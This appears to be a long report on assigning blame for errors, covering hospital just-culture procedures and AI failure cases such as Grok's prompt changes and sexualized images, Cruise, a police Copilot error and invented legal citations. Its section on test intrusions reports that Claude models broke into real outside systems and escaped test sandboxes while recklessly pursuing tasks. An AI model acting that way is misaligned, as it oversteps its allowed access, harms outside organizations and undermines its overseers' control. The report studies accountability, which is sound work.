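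| IT lead | Yes, if a clinician had to approve changes to alerts | Yes, if false alarms were constant | Earlier unapproved changes | Discipline only for skipping the approval |
| Manager | No, unless the hospital had set a minimum time | Perhaps, under the same budget | Ignored complaints about workload | Disputed |
| Executive | Yes, if the hospital's policy required a successful trial | Probably not, after seeing the pilot | Other tools approved after bad trials | Probably culpable |

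The hospital could test whether the nurse made an ordinary mistake by giving 20 other nurses the same case and one minute to decide. If 12 of them sent the patient home, the mistake was ordinary. If only one did, the panel should look harder at the nurse's training and conduct.

The manager's case is harder because the substitution test seems to excuse people when anyone else in the job would have done the same, and Dennis Thompson rejects that excuse. It is a good excuse for a slip, since it shows that the task produces the error. But quadrupling the workload was a deliberate decision, so Reason's later "foresight test" suits it better. That test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average person in the job would recognize as making a serious error more likely. A manager who cut checking time from four minutes to one would find that hard to deny. The guide still recommends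 applying the substitution test afterwards, but the comparison should be with a manager who takes safety seriously, not with whoever else might have accepted the budget.

The procedure separates acts that Vaught's prosecutors treated as one. Her use of the override looks blameless because nurses at Vanderbilt used it all the time. It is less clear whether she was to blame for not reading the label on the vial. Some versions of the substitution test depend on whether other nurses *could* have made the same mistake, and others on whether most *would* have. The reports to ISMP show that other nurses could miss such warnings, but not that most would have. ISMP thinks a just employer would have consoled her for giving the wrong drug and coached her about the risky shortcuts. Some employers would reasonably have gone further and suspended her from giving drugs until she had retrained.

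### Who loses from a just culture?

The family of someone who has died may see these questions as a way to avoid punishing anybody. In *The Nurse Rodonda Vought Case*, published by the forensic science association AAFS, a hospital investigator defends the jury, saying it heard all the evidence, knew that hospital accidents are common, and still convicted. ISMP replies that the jurors heard too little about the hospital's faults. Jurors can reach a fair verdict on the evidence they have and still miss the larger cause, so both views can be true.

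The conflict with justice is smaller than it looks, because the Danish law protects reports of incidents but not of accidents. A similar rule would protect the nurse who called the patient back in time from punishment, but not the nurse whose patient died. Dutch prosecutors can still charge gross negligence, and a court can order a prosecution after a complaint. A family can also receive compensation without the nurse being punished, since the hospital is vicariously liable. Confidentiality is the greater drawback, because Danish officials may not disclose individual reports and the public sees only anonymized summaries. Vanderbilt's secrecy had no such safety purpose, and a just culture should not excuse it.

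Staff also worry that managers decide who was honest and who was reckless. The GAIN guide suggests a panel from safety, operations, management and human resources, which might include the manager who set the one-minute limit. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* adds that professional groups disagree about what conduct is acceptable and that people judge an action more harshly when its outcome was severe. At the hospital, the panel should include nurses from another ward and exclude anyone who set the conditions. It could also first judge the case as if the patient had survived, because changing its verdict after learning of the death would mean punishing bad luck.

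A policy of blaming no one may benefit executives most, because they made the decisions with the widest effects. Patrick Hudson's 2004 version of the procedure, developed with the oil company Shell, tries to prevent this by extending the questions to management. If workers cannot follow a procedure and still get the job done, managers must explain how anyone approved it. The Dutch rules go further by barring prosecutors from using a report as evidence against the person who wrote it, while allowing them to use it against other people. The nurse could then describe the one-minute checks without fear, and prosecutors could use the description against the manager or executive responsible for them.

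### Blameless reviews in software companies

Software companies have gone further than most employers in removing blame. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in a 2012 essay, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. After a failure, the engineers involved explain what they did, what they saw and what they assumed, without fear of punishment. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* recommends the same approach, with reviewers assuming that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had.

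In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, deleted data from the wrong database server while trying to fix a fault. Staff then found that the main backup process had been failing and that the emails warning of this had not arrived. GitLab lost about six hours of users' data. It published a detailed account, in which it concluded that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for them. Dismissing the engineer would not have fixed the backup process or the warning emails.

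The GitLab review also shows where a blameless review can stop too early. When reviewers find that a safeguard had no owner, the next question is who should have appointed one, and that is usually a senior person. A review that treats "no ownership" as the root cause can protect that person more than it protects the engineer, whose actions are already on record.

There is little evidence beyond companies' own accounts that these reviews reduce failures, and the practice may not transfer easily to hospitals. Software systems log every command, so the company often knows what happened even if nobody confesses. A hospital's log would show that the nurse approved the discharge but not what the nurse had read or assumed, so the hospital depends more on the nurse's honesty. Most software outages are also reversible and few leave a grieving family, so a software company can promise not to punish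 anyone more easily than a hospital can.

### How employers handle AI errors

*It was the AI, not me* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026) describes an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources. Of the employees, 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, and 41% of the heads of human resources believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding an AI system's output. Such fear is worse than a reluctance to report errors, because an employee who is afraid to override a bad recommendation lets the error through.

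Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer interviewed for the article, warns against assuming that everyone who feels blamed has been disciplined unfairly. She advises employers to treat AI like any other work tool and to ask whether the employee had training, followed the policy, used judgment and checked the output. An employee who pasted something an AI system made up into a client's document without reading it would deserve discipline, but the case would be different for one who checked carefully and still missed something. Lapointe also opposes automatic penalties for particular mistakes.

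Lapointe's questions are close to Reason's procedure but leave out its test of whether the rule was workable. The nurse had training and a policy that required a human check, and did not check properly. Discipline looks appropriate on Lapointe's questions alone, but much less so once the panel asks how anyone could check a patient's record in one minute. Employers who write AI policies in 2026 could fix this by stating how long a proper review takes and letting staff refuse work that allows less time.

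In IBM's survey, 76% of employees felt safe questioning AI at companies where the head of human resources shared responsibility for deciding which decisions humans should make, compared with 43% where human resources only gave advice. Companies that give human resources this role may treat their staff better in other ways, so the survey does not show that the role itself makes employees feel safer.

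### Do AI laws protect people who report?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It exempts these reports from public records requests, avoiding the mistake that halved reporting in Denmark. It also bans retaliation against employees who disclose a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage such risks, and it requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. None of these provisions covers nurses or others whose employers only use AI.

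Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, so an employer may not dismiss or demote a worker for reporting one. An employer that dismisses or demotes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. A nurse who told regulators that the hospital gave no real support to the staff overseeing its AI would probably qualify for protection once the duty to provide that support applies, in December 2027.

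The same postponed rules will require deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. A nurse's near miss does not have to be reported, so regulators will hear about the failures that people have most reason to hide but not about the more common ones that could have warned them.

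These laws protect people who expose an employer's wrongdoing, not people who admit their own mistakes. Denmark's aviation law does protect people who admit mistakes, and Kentucky has moved in that direction for health care. Dekeseredy and colleagues report that in 2024 Kentucky became the first American state to give health workers immunity from criminal charges for unintentional errors, with exceptions for deliberate or malicious conduct. The immunity does not stop employers from dismissing those workers.

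The hospital could fill part of the gap itself by promising not to discipline anyone who reports a near miss with the AI tool within 72 hours, the reporting deadline in Denmark, unless they were reckless. That promise would not bind a licensing board or a prosecutor, and both acted against Vaught.

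## What followed when people or firms were sanctioned for AI failures?

Most of the evidence on how people react to blame comes from aviation and medicine, but a few AI failures now have a long enough public history to compare who took the blame, what the organization changed and whether the same kind of failure happened again. Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI both developed and deploys on the social network X, has the longest history.

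### Grok's unapproved prompts

In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI writes for the chatbot, told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Babuschkin said the employee, who had come from xAI's rival OpenAI, had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Babuschkin added that Musk had played no part and that the system was "working as it should", since anyone could read the prompt.

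That explanation covered the employee but not xAI's procedures. A new employee had been able to rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without anyone's approval, and another new employee with the same access could have done the same.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on other subjects, including a baseball player's salary, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI said that someone made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. and got around the company's review process. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, the company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

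This was a repeat failure in the strict sense, less than three months after the first. Publicly blaming one employee had not prevented it. But xAI never said whether it disciplined the employee in February, or what happened to those involved in May, so the two incidents provide little evidence about the effect of dismissal. The two people may also have differed in fault. Babuschkin thought the February employee had meant to help, whereas someone who gets around a review at 3 a.m. probably knows it is forbidden. Discipline makes more sense for the second person, but a review that one employee can bypass is a weak defence regardless of who works there.

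Grok generated a reply blaming "some rogue employee at xAI". The reply was not the mini-confession VentureBeat called it, because a chatbot has no information about who edited its instructions.

### Would the promised checks have stopped the July posts?

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and answered questions about a Jewish surname with antisemitic stereotypes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this to an update the previous weekend that told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it.

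xAI gave a different cause. It said that a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions, which told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI apologized, removed the old code and named no employee.

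The promised review only partly addresses this failure. If the weekend instruction was to blame, the change looks deliberate, and a reviewer who knew what Musk wanted would probably have approved it. If xAI's account is right, reviewers either did not see which old instructions the update would switch on or did not test their effects, and a good review should catch such a problem.

xAI's promise of monitoring applied to this failure. The company says its staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8, but Grok kept posting until about 3 p.m. A team on duty all night should have noticed sooner. The team also needed the authority to switch Grok off while engineers looked for the cause, but xAI had not promised to give it that authority.

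Publishing the prompts did some good because outsiders could read the instruction about political correctness. Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, announced the next morning that she was leaving but did not connect her departure with the posts.

### The sexualized images

In December 2025 xAI gave all its users tools for generating and editing images. X users could take a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 of the resulting images. Over half showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% appeared to show minors, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

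This time, no employee had slipped anything past a reviewer. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode". Virginia's attorney general, who sued the company in November 2026, says that its published prompts told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was under age. The state claims that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). No court has ruled on that. If it is true, stricter review of prompt changes could not have helped, because the people with the power to approve changes had chosen the design. Musk himself wrote on January 14, 2026, that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones.

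xAI's May 2025 promise to publish the prompts gave Virginia evidence for its lawsuit.

Monitoring should also have helped, because the flood of images continued for weeks on a public website, visible without special tools. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, an estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people on 40-hour contracts, so that team could not have done the monitoring xAI had promised in May. xAI may have had a separate team for this.

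xAI first limited image tools to paying users. On January 14, 2026, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, and had blocked the generation of such pictures in places where they were illegal. Nine Reuters journalists tested the change over the next two days by uploading photographs of themselves, and Grok met 45 of their 55 requests. It did so in 17 cases after they had said that they would use the pictures to humiliate the person, according to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*.

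The new limits on Grok worked in public but much less well in private chats. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that Grok's public account no longer produced such images in the same large numbers. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

### Who has answered for the images?

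Governments moved quickly. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on January 12, and X announced its restrictions two days later. Formal penalties have taken much longer. By early December 2026, none of the main investigations had led to one:

- **Britain.** Ofcom, the regulator, can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, states that the case is still open, and that it now concerns only illegal content.
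- **The European Union.** The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess the risks of their own services. According to Vergnolle, X has published three annual reports under the Act, and none of them mentioned Grok as a risk.
- **France.** Police searched X's Paris office in February, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) describes. Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May the Paris prosecutor asked judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage at which a suspect has not been charged with or convicted of anything.
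- **The United States.** Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under consumer protection laws.

Only the French case targets executives as well as companies. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the investigation began over alleged abuse of algorithms and later grew to include Grok's sexual deepfakes. The distinction matters for Yaccarino, who left X five months before the image tools reached all users and could not have prevented what followed. Musk ran the companies throughout, and he has called the French investigation politically motivated. Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) reports that in late August the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

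The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, told the Associated Press that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse its tool and that the law should punish them. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that in July the company sued one user whom it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards. Such users are not in a moral crumple zone, because they had control and meant to do harm. But prosecuting them does not change the tool, so other users can make the same request.

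Some of the plaintiffs want changes to the tool more than money. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British MP whom Grok users had targeted, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards. Virginia and Oregon also want court orders. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) lists their maximum penalties for each wilful violation as $2,500 and $25,000 respectively. If each state proved 1,000 such violations, the companies would pay at most $27.5 million in total, which is little for a business of SpaceX's size.

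Ofcom's investigation has already led to one improvement without a penalty. Ofcom found that some pornography on X was open to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The problem was unrelated to Grok. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the law does not let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images. Virginia alleges that users kept making such images in the standalone app and website after X announced its restrictions.

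### Cruise and the missing sentence

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, lost most of its leaders after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

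Cruise's first written report to federal regulators did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. The company's staff had planned to show officials the video without describing it, but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings and nobody told the officials what they had missed. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings began. This is a clear case of the problem of many hands, since any of them could have insisted on mentioning it and each could assume that a colleague would. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive.

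California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The company stopped all its driverless cars, and in November it recalled 950 of them to change how the software responded after a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month, and in December Cruise dismissed nine other leaders and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff.

Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more than the fines that followed. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. That November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which also required a safety compliance programme. Prosecutors charged no individual. The fines total about $2.1 million, or roughly five hours of General Motors' losses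 on Cruise in 2023, which were about $3.5 billion.

Nobody can say whether this combination worked, because although no Cruise car dragged anyone else, Cruise had no driverless service after October 2023. It hired a new chief safety officer and returned to the road in 2024 with human drivers behind the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Most of the 900 people who lost their jobs had nothing to do with the report. Penalties on organizations often harm uninvolved employees, and calculations of deterrence tend to leave out that harm.

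### A football match that never took place

Craig Guildford, chief constable of West Midlands Police in England, also left his post after the force gave officials a false account. Relying on a police assessment, local authorities had barred fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November 2025 match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The assessment cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened. Guildford told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying it had come from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant.

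Guildford left within days. Wood's *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (2026) links his departure to a "damning" report on how the force handled the match. He received £57,800 when he left, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). The report identified several faults besides the invented match, and the wrong answer to Parliament did at least as much damage as the AI error.

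Someone at West Midlands Police asked an AI system about past matches and did not check the answer, and other people passed it on to the authorities deciding on the ban. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, told Guildford, the former chief, three officers and one staff member that it was investigating their conduct. It had by then examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for 'gross misconduct'* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers the invented match. Investigating both a former chief and a member of staff is less likely to make a junior employee the scapegoat than investigating only the person who typed the question.

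Removing a chief constable may still leave the conditions that led to the error unchanged. It does not require analysts to trace each AI answer to a source before using it, or give them time to do so. The force also makes hundreds of assessments that no newspaper examines, so an invented fact in a less controversial one might never be discovered.

### Invented legal citations

Lawyers who ask a chatbot for precedents sometimes get cases that do not exist, and some file them in court. These filings are the most useful AI failures for comparing sanctions, because there are hundreds of them, the mistake is nearly always the same, and judges publish their reasons. In the first case to get worldwide press coverage, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

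The cases then multiplied. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had more than 700 entries by December 2025 and has kept growing. Charlotin said in 2025 that the rate had risen from about two cases a week to two or three a day. Many involve people representing themselves, who have no firm or law licence to lose.

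The database cannot show whether fines have made lawyers more careful, because nobody knows how many court filings are AI-assisted. Many more people now use AI to write court papers, and judges and opposing lawyers now look for invented cases, so courts could catch more of them even if lawyers were making fewer errors per filing. For example, if people filed 10,000 AI-assisted documents in 2023 and courts caught 10 with invented cases, and two years later people filed 1,000,000 and courts caught 700, the number caught would be 70 times higher, but the rate would have fallen from 0.1% to 0.07%.

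It can show how judges divide the blame, and two American decisions from 2025 went opposite ways.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers from Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the same client in California. One lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues, who put it into a brief without knowing that AI had been used. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. When Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing that part of the case, asked about two of the citations, the lawyers filed a corrected version that still contained at least six errors. Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle" and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 towards the costs they had caused. He declined to penalize any individual lawyer because they had admitted their mistakes fully and sincerely.

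In *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prisons. One of them added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, although the firm had warned its lawyers about AI and required them to get approval before using it. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues whose names were on the motions, removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to show the order to their clients, and to the judges and opposing lawyers in their other cases. Manasco argued that the number of earlier cases showed that fines and embarrassment weren't working. She did not penalize the firm, because she thought it had acted reasonably.

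The facts account for much of the difference between the decisions in *Lacey* and *Johnson*, which seem to rest on opposite theories of blame. In *Lacey*, the failure came from a handover between two firms in which nobody was responsible for checking. In *Johnson*, one lawyer knowingly broke a workable rule. Reason's procedure for judging unsafe acts would also give different results for the two cases.

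Economic theory supports penalizing individual lawyers more strongly than penalizing the nurse. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute or two, and only the person holding the document can do it. A nurse with 60 patients an hour has no such easy precaution. But a law firm decides how many hours to bill for a brief, who checks it and which AI tools its lawyers use. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer at the large firm Morgan & Morgan used the firm's own AI platform, and eight of the nine cases in the filing were invented. The judge fined three lawyers $5,000 in total and did not fine the firm. The firm warned its lawyers that they could be fired for citing invented cases and added a notice about the risk to the platform.

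Manasco's decision to spare Butler Snow rewarded the firm for having a policy and investigating itself. Arlen and Kraakman's two-level penalty would also reward a firm for this, but the firm would still pay something. A firm that pays nothing as long as it has a written rule may have little reason to check whether anyone follows it.

American judges normally have less choice about whether to hold a firm responsible. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a firm to share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless circumstances are exceptional. The rule does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, like those in *Johnson*.

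### Do the same lawyers do it again?

Some lawyers repeat the error even while under a judge's scrutiny, as in the second *Lacey* brief. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), a Pennsylvania lawyer accused of using invented quotations responded with a filing that contained more of them. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), a New York lawyer kept filing false citations after warnings, and the judge eventually entered judgment against the lawyer's client, who had not written the filings and could hardly have checked them.

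These repeats happened within one case, often within weeks, and before any final sanction. They show that a warning does not always work, but not what a lawyer does in the year after a fine or suspension.

Repeat offenses by the same firm are harder to find. Charlotin's database lists each decision by case and by whether the person responsible was a lawyer or represented themselves, so a researcher would have to look up where each lawyer worked at the time. Large firms would also look like repeat offenders because they employ more lawyers, as large companies do in other enforcement records. Nobody seems to have published firms' offense rates per lawyer before and after a sanction.

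That study is feasible, however. A researcher could take the lawyers and firms that judges had sanctioned by the end of 2025, list everything they filed in federal courts in 2026 and check whether the cited cases exist. Software can do most of the checking. Comparing firms that paid, as in *Lacey*, with firms whose lawyers paid alone, as in *Johnson*, would address the central question more directly than any other evidence on AI now available. The researcher would have to account for judges' tendency to spare firms that already have good rules.

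### Intrusions during safety tests

In most of these cases, a person asked an AI system for something and failed to check the result. During 2026, several AI companies found that their models had caused harm while nobody was directing each step. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The staff who set up the tests had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet.

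*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) faults the setup, the false information given to the models, and the models' own behaviour. Anthropic judged that behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company intends. The models came across evidence that their surroundings were real, but gave it too little weight and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

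Dividing fault in this way helps show what needs repair. A company that fixed only the internet connection would still have a model inclined to ignore warning signs, and one that fixed only the model would still have a faulty connection in its test. But this does not divide responsibility between the model and the company. If AI systems are not moral agents, the people who trained the model are responsible for its share of the fault, and the people who designed and checked the test are responsible for the setup's share. Anthropic is responsible for both, because it trained the models and chose to test them. The same would be true at the hospital if an inquiry found that a death was "half the tool's fault".

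Anthropic reported a large improvement afterwards. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security (2026). The new model also suspected more often that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Nobody outside the company had punished Anthropic when it made the change, so the improvement is evidence that exposure can work but doesn't show the effect of penalties.

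Like Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. By October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. No regulator has publicly sought to penalize the engineers who set up the tests.

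### What can so few cases show?

These cases cannot show whether blaming individuals or organizations works better. Only the cases involving lawyers include similar organizations that had the same failure but received different penalties, and nobody has followed up on the outcomes. Several investigations are still open, and Cruise closed its robotaxi service before anyone could judge the result.

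The selection is also skewed toward failures that journalists, judges or users could see. Grok has so many entries partly because its answers appear in public, where thousands of people look for mistakes. A hospital whose triage tool failed as often might have no entries.

X restricted Grok's images, Cruise recalled its cars and Butler Snow tightened its controls before any of them had paid a penalty or received a final ruling. The same was true of Uber after the Tempe crash and of Boeing. Public exposure and the threat of losing permission to operate came first, and fines and convictions came too late to explain the earliest repairs. Those penalties could still influence other organizations, but a list of cases cannot show whether they did.

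| Case | Who took the blame | What the organization changed | Did the same kind of failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | One employee | Reversed the edit | Yes, in May 2025 |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | An unnamed person who got around review | Published prompts; promised stricter review and constant monitoring | Partly, in July 2025: harmful instructions went live again, and Grok kept posting for 16 hours |
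| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | A code update; xAI apologized | Removed the old code | Not in the image affair, which came from the product's design |
| Grok's sexualized images, from December 2025 | Users, according to the company; the company and Musk, according to prosecutors and states | Limited image tools on X | It never fully stopped; investigations remain open |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Chief executive resigned, nine leaders dismissed; company fined and prosecuted | Recalled cars; hired a safety chief; returned with human drivers | No, but it ran no more driverless cars |
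| West Midlands Police, 2025–26 | Chief constable left; five people under investigation | Replaced its chief; other changes unclear | Unknown |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, 2025 | Two law firms | Corrected the brief, with errors remaining | Yes, within the case; unknown since |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, 2025 | Three lawyers, not their firm | Firm tightened its controls | Unknown |
| Anthropic's test intrusions, 2026 | The model and the test setup, according to Anthropic | Newer model breaks out of tests far less often | Four incidents before the change; too early to tell since |
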